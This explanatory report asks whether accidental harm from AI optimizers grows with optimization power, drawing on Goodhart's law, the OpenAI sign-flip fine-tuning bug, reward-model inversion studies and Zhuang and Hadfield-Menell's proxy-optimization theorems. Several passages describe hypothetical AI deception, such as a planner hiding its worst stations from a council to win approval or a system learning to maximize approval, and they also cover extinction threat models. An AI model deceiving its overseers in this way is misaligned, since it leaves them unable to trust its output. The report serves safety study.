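# Whether accidental harms from AI stay bounded as optimization power grows

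## Accidental harm, adversarial harm and optimization power

An AI system can hurt people without containing any information about them. Suppose a city government asks a system to design the rail and bus network for a new town. The system receives a map, data on soil and terrain, the price of track and tunnels, and the number of trips between each pair of districts. It searches through possible networks and returns the one with the shortest total travel time that fits the budget. Its data doesn't cover noise, sleep, dark underpasses or wheelchair access, so the design it returns could run a viaduct past bedroom windows and keep residents awake.

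Researchers disagree about whether accidental harm grows as the search gets stronger. Some think it stays roughly the same, because searching harder for short journeys doesn't involve searching harder for ways to keep people awake. Others think a stronger search uses more of the resources people need and finds stranger designs, in which effects nobody modelled become large. Much of the disagreement comes from loosely used terms, so this section defines them first.

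### The basic terms

An optimizer is a process that searches among options and picks those scoring highest on some objective. The objective is a proxy because it captures only part of what people care about. True utility is how good an outcome is, counting everything people care about. An unmentioned feature is something people care about that the proxy leaves out. In the new town, travel time within the budget is the proxy and quiet is an unmentioned feature.

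*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers cannot in practice translate their intent perfectly into a formal objective, so some misspecification always remains. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) suggests this is because concepts like "happiness" or "being alive" rest on abstractions that are hard to ground in physics. Even a decent objective isn't enough if the system lacks relevant information. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the street. The rule against hitting obstacles was a good one, but the cars lacked the information that a gull moves if a car edges towards it.

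Accidental harm, or a side effect, is harm that played no part in why the optimizer chose an option. In an adversarial failure, the search selects options because they work against people. For example, if the transport system earns its score from the city council's approval and can predict the council's reactions well, the search may settle on drawings that hide the worst stations, because hiding them wins approval.

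That second system has a human model, meaning information inside it about how people think, behave or judge. The transport case is adapted from *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019), which argues for more work on systems without such models, partly because a system that can predict approval may learn to produce designs that merely look good. The paper also admits that even tasks that seem unrelated to people leak some information about them. The table of trips, for example, records how people travel. Having no human model is therefore a matter of degree, and the system in the opening example is near the bottom of the scale.

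Other publications define "accident" differently. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, classifies harms by what people intended. Under that scheme, a council misled by its own software would suffer an "unintentional" harm, which this report would class as an adversarial failure. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) compares inconsistent failures, in which the system goes wrong in a different way on each try, to industrial accidents. Accidental harm as defined here can be completely consistent, as with the viaduct that keeps people awake every night.

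The last of the basic terms is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the true goal once someone optimizes it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four ways for this to happen:

- regressional: the search selects for the noise in the proxy along with the goal
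- extremal: the search moves the world to states where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds
- causal: an intervention breaks the link that made the proxy informative
- adversarial: an agent with different goals breaks it

Adversarial Goodhart is the only kind of Goodhart effect that needs an opponent, so optimizing a proxy can still cause harm when there is no opponent. The harm isn't necessarily large, since regressional Goodhart may only make the new network somewhat worse than its score suggested.

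### Optimization power in bits

"Stronger search" needs a measure, and Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed one. Rank all possible outcomes by the optimizer's own preferences. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one it reached, and divide by the total number of outcomes. This share is the size of the target that the optimizer hit, and its power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal:

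$$\text{power} = \log_2 \frac{\text{all outcomes}}{\text{outcomes at least as good}}$$

If a system scores 1,024 candidate networks and returns the best one, it has exerted 10 bits of optimization power, because one network in 1,024 does that well and 1,024 is $2^{10}$. If the candidates are a random sample from a much larger set of designs, the figure is about 10, since the best of the sample is only near the top 1/1,024 of the whole set. Each doubling of the candidates adds one bit. A one-in-a-million design comes to 19.9 bits, the figure in the forum post *How to measure optimisation power*. Going from 10 bits to 20 by drawing designs at random therefore takes about a thousand times as many draws.

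Few real optimizers work by random sampling. Yudkowsky gives the example of shuffling the letters in a book. It would take far more than a trillion shuffles to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's, yet Shakespeare wrote several. A process that improves a design step by step can reach results that random sampling would never reach, and its optimization power in bits can be correspondingly large.

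The measure is limited partly because it depends on which designs count as possible. Adding a billion absurd networks to the list makes any sensible network look impressive. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate the figure exactly for most real problems, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reviews it alongside several other proposals. Bits also measure how hard an option is to find, not how good it is. *How to measure optimisation power* gives the example of a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, which would be nothing to fear.

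The most important feature of the formula for accidental harm is that it uses the optimizer's ranking of outcomes, which here means the proxy's. Two systems can therefore each exert 20 bits of optimization power, one harmlessly and the other while doing terrible harm to people nearby. The definition doesn't specify how harm changes as the number of bits increases.

### Three relations between a harm and the search

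*Optimization Amplifies* (Garrabrant, 2018) uses a simple example to show how selection can make rare events likely. A single number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has about a 0.003% chance of exceeding 4 (Garrabrant's figure of 0.006% matches the chance for both tails combined). The largest of 1,024 such numbers has about a 3% chance of exceeding 4, and the largest of $2^{20}$, roughly a million, is practically certain to. Garrabrant concludes that any optimization at all, adversarial or not, drastically changes small probabilities and small errors.

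But the winner is extreme in the quantity the search selected for. Suppose each number also carries a tag, a second random number drawn independently from the same bell curve. The winner's tag has a 0.003% chance of exceeding 4, however many candidates there were. So whether a given harm grows with more search depends on whether it behaves like the score or like the tag.

A harm behaves like the tag when it is unrelated to what the search selects. Say that one candidate network in fifty has red and green signs that colour-blind passengers can't tell apart, and that sign colour enters neither the travel-time calculation nor the budget. The best of 1,024 networks then has bad signs with a chance of one in fifty, and so does the best of a million. In symbols, for every number of bits $n$,

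$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{score in the top } 2^{-n}) = P(\text{harm}).$$

Other harms are side effects of what the search selects. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that doesn't slow down for puddles and splashes nearby pedestrians. Driving fast through puddles reduces travel time, so a stronger search for short travel times will tend to splash more pedestrians. The size of the increase depends on how strongly score and harm are correlated. If both follow bell curves and their correlation is 0.5, the best of 1,024 options scores about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and its expected harm is 1.6 standard deviations above average. The best of $2^{20}$ options scores about 4.9, with an expected harm of 2.4. Doubling the optimization from 10 bits to 20 therefore raises the expected harm by only about half. These figures hold only while both curves keep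 their shape and the correlation stays the same. The correlation can also be negative. A network with fewer level crossings may be both faster and safer, in which case a stronger search reduces the harm.

Finally, in the adversarial case, the harm is useful to the optimizer. For example, misleading the council raises the drawings' score, so a stronger search finds more deceptions and more effective ones.

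A harm is a side effect if the plan would work just as well without it, with everything else unchanged, and useful if the plan would work less well. A car that splashes pedestrians would arrive at the same minute if they all had perfect umbrellas, so the splashing is a side effect. A design that wins approval because its drawings mislead the council would lose that approval if the council saw through them, so the deception is useful. The same physical damage can be either kind. If a search routes a railway through occupied houses because that is the shortest way, the loss of the homes is a side effect. If it picks a plan that clears the houses because the residents would otherwise block construction, the loss of the homes is useful.

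The dispute over accidental harm is about how the harms that matter relate to the system's score. People who expect the harm to stay bounded think that most of what a people-blind system does to people is unrelated to its score, or only weakly tied to it, while people who expect the harm to grow think that such ties are common and get stronger at the extremes. Many on both sides share Karnofsky's intuition, in *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, that a system that aims for the wrong states of the world is much more dangerous than one that "just does incidental or accidental damage". This seems plausible as a comparison between typical systems, but it doesn't resolve the dispute, because one system can do both. An optimizer that aims very hard at the fastest possible network is aiming at the wrong state of the world, and all the damage it does to the town may still be incidental.

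### What "bounded" can mean

Harm that is bounded in the strictest sense, like that from the confusing signs, doesn't grow with optimization power. Total harm can still rise as more people use the system. If each town has a one in fifty chance of getting bad signs, we'd expect two hundred of ten thousand towns to get them. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that emerged only after the product reached Asia. This happened because the robot had reached homes where people sleep on the floor, not because it had become better at searching.

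Bounded harm can also mean harm that grows until it reaches a maximum. A transport network that disturbs people's sleep can at most keep everyone in town awake. How reassuring this is depends on how high the maximum is, because harm that stops at the death of every human being is also bounded.

People also call harm bounded when they mean that it stays small at any optimization power reachable in practice, though this isn't strictly a bound. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, expected harm has no ceiling, but raising it to 10 standard deviations above average requires a score 20 standard deviations above average, which is nearly 300 bits of optimization. No one will reach that by drawing designs at random, but a search that builds on its own partial successes doesn't face the same limit. Whether harm stays small in practice therefore depends on the methods and hardware available, so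 a claim that it does can become false as they improve.

### How much optimization, and for which goals

Kovarik and colleagues define the weak version of extinction-level Goodhart's law as the claim that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, results in human extinction. They set out an argument for this claim but take no position on whether it is true. The argument is that attempts to specify human values will be imperfect, and an imperfect goal creates incentives to disrupt the environment, since a system can modify or dismantle almost anything for resources. People depend on that environment to live, and may also try to stop the disruption. Restrictions on a powerful enough system fail because the world offers many ways around them. The argument involves two of the relations above: people may die as a side effect of the system using their surroundings for something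 else, or because they stood in its way, in which case the harm is useful to its goal.

A good deal depends on the order of the words "every" and "some" in such a claim:

1. The weak claim: for virtually every misspecified goal, there is some level of optimization power at which pursuing it causes extinction.
2. The uniform claim: there is some single level of optimization power beyond which pursuing virtually any misspecified goal causes extinction.
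3. A quantitative claim: a statement of how much optimization leads to how bad an outcome, given how good the specification is.

Suppose, for illustration, that a crude specification becomes lethal at 50 bits, a better one at 500, a careful one at 5,000, and so on without end. The weak claim is then true, because every specification becomes lethal at some level, but the uniform claim is false, because no single level is lethal for every specification. If the thresholds had a largest value, that level would be lethal for all specifications and the uniform claim would be true. Even then, the largest threshold would be of little use to someone building a system, who needs to know the lowest dangerous level for their particular goal.

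For a given goal, there are several such amounts of optimization. Past the first, more optimization stops helping. Past the second, people would have been better off without any optimization. Past the third, if the law holds, everyone dies. If these points lie far apart, people have time to react because things get visibly worse well before they become fatal, but there may be no warning if the points are close together.

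Garrabrant illustrates the tradeoff between optimization power and precision with a small example. If you draw ten random numbers between 0 and 1 (about 3 bits of optimization) and keep the one furthest from 0.499, the result lies near 0 or near 1 with about equal chances, and changing the target to 0.501 makes almost no difference. With a million numbers (about 20 bits), a target of 0.499 almost certainly yields a number next to 1, while 0.501 yields one next to 0. An error of 0.002 in the specification is therefore negligible at 3 bits but almost always determines the outcome at 20. The example is artificial because the two ends of the interval are nearly tied by construction, and how often real goals have such near-ties is an empirical question.

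Real-world estimates are hard to obtain. Kovarik and colleagues list conditions that a model must meet before it can inform the argument. Among other things, it must allow almost any part of the environment to be dismantled, include outcomes that represent extinction, and not treat "harm" as a predefined action available to the agent. Coast Runners, a boat-racing video game familiar from AI safety research, fails because a player can crash the boat but no outcome in the game represents human extinction. A model that meets every condition may be too complicated to analyse rigorously, and experiments may require building ever more powerful systems.

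A person can accept the weak claim and still expect no disaster. Kovarik and colleagues intend it to be conservative enough for sceptics of AI risk to accept, because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimization, and the necessary power may never be achievable. Builders can also avoid disaster by choosing goals that don't reward endless search, such as finding any network with an average journey under thirty minutes and then stopping. Or they can optimize until results begin to get worse, improve the specification, and continue. This works only if people notice the decline in time. Kovarik and colleagues also point out that repeated correction by human feedback can itself become a target, so that over the long run the system maximizes human approval. A transport system trained this way would start to take people into account, and misleading drawings could increase their approval.

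## The argument that indifference keeps harm bounded

The case for expecting accidental harm to stay flat starts from ignorance. The transport system in the new town has no data about sleep, so it can't tell a network that keeps people awake from one that doesn't, and a search can't favour a property that it can't detect. Running it for another week may shorten the journeys, but the system still won't have any information about bedrooms. Written out, the argument goes:

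1. A system without human models can't select options because they harm people.
2. Harm that the search doesn't select for turns up at a rate set by the world, meaning by how common it is among the available options.
3. More optimization power only makes the search select harder for whatever it already selects for.
4. Therefore more optimization power doesn't raise the rate of harm.

On this argument, harm is bounded in the strictest sense, because it does not grow at all as optimization power grows. The clearest case is probably a program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself. A version a thousand times stronger would be better at Go, but nobody expects it to be better at insulting its opponents. If the argument generalized to systems that act in the world, it would be very good news, because developers could limit the damage by withholding information from a system, without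 having to write down what people value.

Kumar and Garrabrant come close to the first premise in their 2019 post on human models. They write that a system can manipulate people much more easily if it has a good psychological model of them, and that the very worst outcomes depend on information in human models. The rest of the argument is a reconstruction. They never claim that the side effects of a system without human models stay constant as it becomes more capable, and they compare systems with and without human models, not weaker and stronger versions of the same system. They also call for more research on measuring negative side effects, which suggests they don't expect the problem to resolve itself. Still, the claim that systems without human models are safer is easy to confuse with the claim that the harm they do doesn't grow, so it helps to check how much Kumar and Garrabrant's argument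 supports.

### The risk from bugs

Suppose a team has a complete and correct theory of how to build a safe system, and then makes a mistake in the code. The system's behaviour still depends on its knowledge in some way, but the bug has changed that dependence in a direction nobody planned. Kumar and Garrabrant think that incorrect behaviour is more dangerous when it depends on human preferences than when it doesn't. They would therefore like the mutual information between the system's knowledge and human preferences to be low. (Mutual information is the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another, measured in bits.)

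They picture a space of possible implementations, where distance from the intended design reflects how badly bugs have distorted it. Since the first system anyone builds may differ slightly from the intended design, every implementation close to that design ought to be safe. In their toy example, developers mean a system for a limited task, but it ends up optimizing without limit, with the sign of its objective reversed. If the objective was about solving puzzles, the system would optimize for failing at them, and if it was about human preferences, the system would optimize for violating them.

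Kumar and Garrabrant list two more dangers under the same heading. A system that predicts people accurately is, in their view, close in design to one that manipulates them. And if a system accurately encodes human values and cares about satisfying them, other actors can gain leverage over it by threatening those values. The threat problem doesn't really need a bug, since anyone who cares about something can face threats against it. (They also argue that people can audit a system more reliably if it can't predict the auditors' judgement.)

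A simple calculation supports the argument. Suppose one of 1,024 possible situations would be the worst for a particular person, and nothing in the system's data or objective gives any information about which one it is. The system then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of bringing about that situation, however long it searches, because it has nothing to check its guesses against. Each bit of information about the person can at most double this chance, so ten bits are enough to make that outcome certain. If a system has all ten bits because its developers want it to help that person, a flipped sign in its objective would make it seek the worst situation instead of avoiding it.

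But ignorance protects people only from harm that depends on the details of their preferences. Suppose the builders of the new town's railway don't know whether the residents go to bed at nine or at midnight. They can't time the noisiest work to wake the most people, but if they work around the clock, they will wake everybody anyway. The mutual information between their plans and the residents' bedtimes is zero, and the harm is about as large as noise can make it. Poisoned water and missing food also hurt people with almost any preferences. So low mutual information doesn't guarantee the second premise, that unselected harm occurs at a fixed rate.

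### The sign error at OpenAI

Kumar and Garrabrant published their toy example in February 2019. Later that year, OpenAI reported a real case in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Its researchers trained a language model to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. Human labellers picked the best of four possible continuations for each excerpt. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts human judgements, and then trained the language model to earn high scores from it.

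Training against the reward alone tends to ruin the language, so the researchers also penalized the model for drifting away from its original way of writing. Write $\rho(y)$ for the probability that the original model gives to a continuation $y$, $r(y)$ for the reward, and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. The ideal result of the training is then a model that produces $y$ with probability proportional to

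$$\rho(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The model should prefer text that is both likely as ordinary English and highly rated. In their sentiment experiments, the researchers adjusted $\beta$ so that the model drifted 10 nats, or about 14 bits, from the original. Keeping only the best 1 in 22,000 of the original model's continuations would produce the same drift.

During one run, a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. In effect, $r(y)$ in the formula became $-r(y)$ while $\rho(y)$ stayed in place, so the model was optimized for negative sentiment but still wrote fluent English. The labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write only that, which the researchers called "maximally bad output". They were asleep at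 the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

To go this wrong, the system needed two kinds of information about people: what the labellers disliked, which came from the reward model, and how people write, which came from the original language model. Without the reward model, the flipped sign would have had no human preferences to reverse, and without the language model, the output would have been gibberish. By contrast, if the sign of the transport system's objective were reversed, the system would return the slowest network it could find, and the council would reject the plan before construction began.

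People make the same kind of error. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering cites the 2016 theft of emails from John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. A member of the campaign's IT staff looked at a fraudulent message and replied that it was "legitimate" when he had meant to type "illegitimate". The reply did harm because it was almost right, while a correct or meaningless one would have done none.

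OpenAI's bug is a single incident, and it produced only unpleasant text. There is now somewhat more systematic evidence that a small change can make a system that recognizes harm prefer it. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) further trained two open reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers, either all medical or all financial, with the harmful answer in each pair marked as the better one. The model built on Meta's Llama had never preferred the harmful answer in their tests before this training. After the medical training, it preferred the harmful answer in 86% of pairs from seven other fields, including law, sport and home repair, and after the financial training it did so in 97%. It lost only about five points on a standard benchmark for reward models, so it still worked well in most other ways. When the 1,000 pairs instead rewarded politeness, the model still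 preferred sound advice about nine times in ten.

The inversion was less complete than these figures may suggest. The model had preferred sound advice by an average of about 37 points on its own scale, but after the inversion it preferred harmful advice by only about 3. On open-ended questions, such as what to do when bored, it favoured the harmful answer in 17% of pairs after the medical training and 37% after the financial training. Puri and Prakash also reversed the labels on purpose, but a clerical error could plausibly reverse a thousand labels in one field, so the result fits Kumar and Garrabrant's picture of dangerous designs sitting close to useful ones. No matching measurement exists for systems without human models, and it's hard to see what one would look like, since such systems have no preference about advice to invert.

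### A ceiling on severity

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) had already argued for keeping some information about people out of early systems. He used "hyperexistential risk" for an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. The field's standard example of an indifferent optimizer is a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. A system that contains a full description of human values also contains the information needed to find the worst possible violation of them, and a flipped sign in its objective could make it search for that violation. If the system has no information about which states people would consider worse than death, flipping the sign doesn't lead it to any such state.

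Some information about people is therefore more dangerous than the rest. In an entry for the online encyclopedia Arbital, Yudkowsky suggests that people who label examples for a system could give "dead" and "worse than dead" the same bad label, so that the system never learns which is worse. OpenAI's bug is a small example of the danger. Labellers were instructed to give one kind of text especially low ratings, and the reversed training led the model to produce that kind. If all bad text had received the same label, this result would have been less likely.

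People who make this argument often contrast two extremely powerful machines, one that maximizes paperclips and one that maximizes something like happiness. The paperclip maximizer's failure would ordinarily be extinction, because it uses up what people need to live and its objective doesn't otherwise involve them. The happiness maximizer's objective is about brains, so when it goes wrong it may keep the brains and do something terrible to them that could look like torture.

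Reducing Suffering describes two versions of this second failure. In one, the sign flips and the machine creates as much of what people hate as it can. In the other, the machine is instructed to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its model of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and it fills the universe with minds that suffer from severe mental illness. The essay predicts far less suffering per unit of resources in the second case, because the machine isn't optimizing for suffering. That supports the idea that accidental harm is milder than harm a search aims at, though this accident would still be a catastrophe on a cosmic scale.

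The comparison doesn't always favour the paperclip maximizer. Reducing Suffering points out that a machine with slightly wrong human values might still avoid creating the worst kinds of agony, whereas a paperclip maximizer would have no inhibition against simulating people in unbearable pain if that helped its calculations. The essay leaves open which kind of machine is worse overall. Kumar and Garrabrant have the opposite worry, that a system which models people in detail might create beings that can suffer. A very capable paperclip maximizer might also learn about people while gathering resources, and some researchers expect the advantage of leaving out human models to reverse at that point.

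Even if the contrast is right, it only supports a limit on how badly each person is harmed, since a system that has no information about people is unlikely to do anything much worse to them than kill them. This limit is somewhat approximate, because accidents can also starve or injure people slowly. It also doesn't settle whether harm grows with optimization power. A system could cause no deaths at 20 bits, a thousand at 50 and eight billion at 100 and still stay within the limit.

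Yudkowsky writes in his own Arbital entry that any system powerful enough to do something decisive for the world seems unavoidably close to one that would destroy the world if someone removed its internal limits. He thinks people can stay well clear of fates worse than death because these are a narrow target that a system would have to identify specifically. He considers extinction a much broader target, since most simple goals would involve rearranging the universe in a way that kills everyone. By the earlier calculation, a system needs many bits of information about people to hit the narrow target but few or none to hit the broad one. Ignorance of people therefore gives the least protection against extinction, the catastrophe an indifferent system is most likely to cause.

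### The argument in a simple model

A toy model can test the stronger conclusion, that harm doesn't grow at all. It's an illustration with made-up quantities, so its numbers don't estimate the danger of any real system. As in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, each of $N$ designs has a performance score $S$ and a harm score $H$, both from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but the correlation $r$ can now take any value. One way to construct such scores is

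$$H = rS + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ is a third number from the same bell curve, independent of $S$. It stands for everything about a design that affects harm but has nothing to do with performance.

For comparison, a malicious search picks the most harmful design, which has an average harm score of 3.24 among 1,000 designs and 4.86 among 1,000,000. An indifferent search picks by $S$ alone. Since $Z$ doesn't affect the choice, it still averages zero, and the expected harm of the chosen design is $r$ times those figures. The table also gives the chance that the chosen design is extremely harmful, meaning more than 3 standard deviations above average.

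| What the search selects | Expected harm, N = 1,000 | Expected harm, N = 1,000,000 | Chance of extreme harm, N = 1,000 | Chance of extreme harm, N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, r = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Performance, r = 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.46 | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Harm | 3.24 | 4.86 | 74% | almost 100% |

When $r = 0$, harm behaves like the independent tag in the earlier example, so the argument holds fully and an indifferent optimizer does far less harm than a malicious one.

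Even a weak correlation of 0.3, where performance accounts for only 9% of the variation in harm, makes expected harm rise with more search. The chance of extreme harm rises much faster than the average, reaching about 13 times the rate for a random design at $N = 1{,}000$ and about 40 times that rate at $N = 1{,}000{,}000$. The system still has no information about people and selects nothing because it hurts them, so the argument's first premise is true, but its conclusion is false.

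The second premise is false. "Harm that the search doesn't select for" includes both harm unrelated to the score, like the confusing signs, and side effects of a good score, like the splashed pedestrians. Only the unrelated harm stays as common among the options the search selects as among all the available options.

The model also gives some support to the view that harm stays bounded, because the expected harm grows slowly. An indifferent search with $r = 0.3$ would need more than $10^{26}$ designs, or about 88 bits of optimization power, to match what a malicious search achieves with 1,000. This result depends on the bell curves, and heavy-tailed quantities, whose extreme values are far more common, can behave very differently.

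Zero correlation between harm and performance isn't enough to rescue the argument either, because the argument needs the two to be fully independent, even at the extremes. Zero correlation implies independence for scores built like $S$ and $H$ above, but not in general. Suppose instead that harm depends on how unusual a design's performance is, in either direction, so that $H = S^2 - 1$. Average harm across the designs is still zero, and so is the correlation with performance, because very slow networks are as harmful as very fast ones. But the search keeps only the very fast ones. Expected harm is then about 9.6 for the best of 1,000 designs and 22.7 for the best of 1,000,000, on a scale where the standard deviation is about 1.4. A developer who checked a random sample of designs for a correlation would find none, and would badly underestimate the harm from the design the search selects.

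Everything so far also assumes that the stronger search draws more designs from the same pool. In practice a more capable system may draw from a different one. An early version of the transport system might only choose where to lay track. A later version might also propose diverting the river or moving a district. If the average design in the pool has harm $\mu$ and the spread of harm is $\sigma$, the expected harm of the winner is

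$$\mu + r\sigma m_N,$$

where $m_N$ is the expected performance of the best of $N$, in standard deviations. Setting $r = 0$ removes the second term and leaves $\mu$ untouched. If the designs that a stronger system can consider are more disruptive on average, harm rises with the system's power even though the search itself is completely neutral about it.

So the argument is valid if harm is independent of performance and the distribution of designs stays fixed, and it depends entirely on these two assumptions. Neither follows from the system's ignorance about people. The location of the town's houses determines whether the fastest route runs past bedrooms, and what stronger systems can build determines whether they consider more disruptive designs.

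## How optimizing some things drains resources from others

Harm is unlikely to be independent of performance when avoiding it uses resources that could improve the score. Suppose a design for the new town's network includes noise walls along the viaduct and lamps in the underpasses. Both cost money and neither shortens a journey, so the search will select a higher-scoring design that leaves them out and spends the money on faster track. The system still has no data about noise or darkness, and it isn't searching for ways to cause either.

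In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that a system whose objective depends on only $k$ of $n$ variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold, including his food.

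The word "often" in Russell's remark is necessary because optimization doesn't push every variable to an extreme. Sign colour, for example, uses no extra resources and doesn't affect travel time, so optimizing travel time doesn't push it in any direction. Russell also doesn't explain why a variable that people care about should go to the bad extreme instead of the good one. This happens because resources are limited and good things usually require them.

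### The model and its first theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. A state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. Each number measures one feature that people care about, and higher is better. They assume the following:

- True utility $U(s)$ rises with every feature.
- A cost function $C(s)$ also rises with every feature, and only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are affordable.
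- Each feature $i$ has a lower bound $b_i$, the lowest value it can take.
- The proxy depends on only $J$ of the $L$ features, where $J$ is smaller than $L$. It rises with each of those and ignores the rest.

The optimizer starts in some state and changes it continuously, staying within the budget, until the proxy is as high as possible. If the proxy has no maximum, the optimizer keeps raising it forever. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the optimizer works.

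Their Theorem 1 is that if the process settles in some state, every unmentioned feature is at its lower bound there. The proof is short. Suppose the optimizer settled in a state $s$ where an unmentioned feature $k$ was still above its lower bound. Lower $k$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The proxy score stays the same, because the proxy ignores $k$, but the cost falls. The saving pays for a small increase $\delta$ in some feature $j$ that the proxy does count. Writing $e_i$ for a change of one unit in feature $i$ alone, the new state is

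$$s' = s - \varepsilon e_k + \delta e_j.$$

This state is within the resource limit and has a higher proxy score than $s$, so the optimizer wouldn't have stopped at $s$.

The proof doesn't require the optimizer to have any information about feature $k$. A search that can't detect $k$ can still favour states with more revenue or faster trains, and no resources go to $k$ in the states that score highest on those features.

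The proof requires that lowering $k$ saves resources, which in practice it sometimes doesn't. If the town's train drivers can't sleep, the trains run late, so a system scored on actual journey times has a reason to let them sleep. That reason covers only as much sleep as the drivers need to keep the trains on time, and it disappears if a later version of the system can run trains without drivers.

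An optimizer in this model can also be wasteful. A change that raises one proxy feature by a tiny $\varepsilon$ and cuts an unmentioned feature by $1/\varepsilon$ counts as progress, because the proxy score goes up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if people have to plan for the worst such optimizer, they can do no better than switch it off immediately and gain nothing. They call this result unsatisfying and then study an "efficient" optimizer, which lowers unmentioned features only when doing so helps raise the proxy. A system that gives no weight to people's interests has no reason to seek out pointless destruction, or to avoid it unless the destruction uses up something the system needs.

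### A recommendation system

The paper's own example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue ($a$), the quality of engagement ($q$), the diversity of content ($d$) and the well-being of the community ($w$). Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, which the model represents with a cap on the sum of squares:

$$U = a + q + d + w, \qquad a^2 + q^2 + d^2 + w^2 \le 100.$$

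The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy, because revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard. The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, where diversity and well-being are high. True utility rises at first, levels off, and then drops below its starting value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every other pair of features as the proxy, and true utility ended below its starting value each time.

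For example, suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. If the system raises the first two together and wastes nothing, the total climbs to its maximum of 20, where all four features equal 5. But the proxy is still rising at that point, so the system continues until revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, for a total of 14.1.

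In this example, the final total rises with each feature that the designers add to the proxy, from 10 with one feature to 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. A proxy that leaves out a single feature therefore makes people better off, raising the total from 16 to 17.3, even though the omitted feature drops to zero. Theorem 1 determines where the unmentioned features end up, but people's total loss depends on how much those features were worth and what replaced them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that the end state may not even be suboptimal.

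These totals assume that no feature can go below zero. The example needs this limit because squaring gives −5 the same cost as 5, so if negative values were allowed, cost would no longer rise with every feature.

### When the loss has no limit

People can lose an unlimited amount only if some unmentioned feature can fall very far. Theorem 2 makes this exact, using a condition called compactness. Ignoring the lower bounds $b_i$, the condition is that for every utility level $u$, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction leads to states that either violate the constraint or have utility below $u$.

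If compactness holds, then for any incomplete proxy, any feature it omits and any utility level $u$, however low, there is a threshold for that feature's lower bound. When the bound is below this threshold, optimization eventually brings true utility down to $u$ or lower. If compactness fails, an optimizer can push at least one incomplete proxy to its limit while true utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

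The proof of the first half resembles the proof of Theorem 1. Among the feasible states with utility of at least $u$, compactness guarantees that one has the highest proxy score. If the lower bound leaves room to reduce the unmentioned feature further from that state, the freed resources can be used to raise the proxy score above this maximum. The optimizer will then eventually pass the maximum, and every state with a higher score has utility below $u$.

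Diminishing returns make compactness likely. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research edited by Rohin Shah, lists the conditions. The resources needed to raise a feature, and the benefit of raising it, must not depend on the other features. Each unit must always use at least some fixed amount of resources, and the benefit of further units must shrink towards zero. A tenth hour of video a day is worth much less to a viewer than the first, but a system that maximizes hours watched will keep using whatever resources are left to add more hours. Shah comments that such a system moves the resources an omitted feature was using to other features.

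### An example with two features

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a smaller example that is easy to check by hand. People care about two features, say happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, and true utility is $x + y$. Neither feature can fall below zero, and the budget is

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

The best achievable state has $x = y \approx 3.32$, with a utility of about 6.64. Suppose beauty is too hard to measure and the proxy is $x$ alone. The optimizer then sets $y$ to zero to raise $x$ as far as possible. This gives $2^x = 19$ and $x \approx 4.25$, so true utility is also about 4.25.

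Whether people lose depends on where they started. Utility ends at about 4.25, which is a loss for people who started at $(3, 3)$ with a utility of 6 but a gain for those who started at $(2, 2)$ with a utility of 4, even though the optimizer has destroyed all the beauty in their world.

The table shows how the harm grows along the route from $(3, 3)$ when an optimizer gives up beauty only as needed to stay within the budget. The last column converts its progress into bits, using the share of all states within the budget that have at least that much happiness and counting every state equally.

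| Happiness | Beauty | True utility | Beauty lost per extra unit of happiness | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 | 9 | 8.5 |
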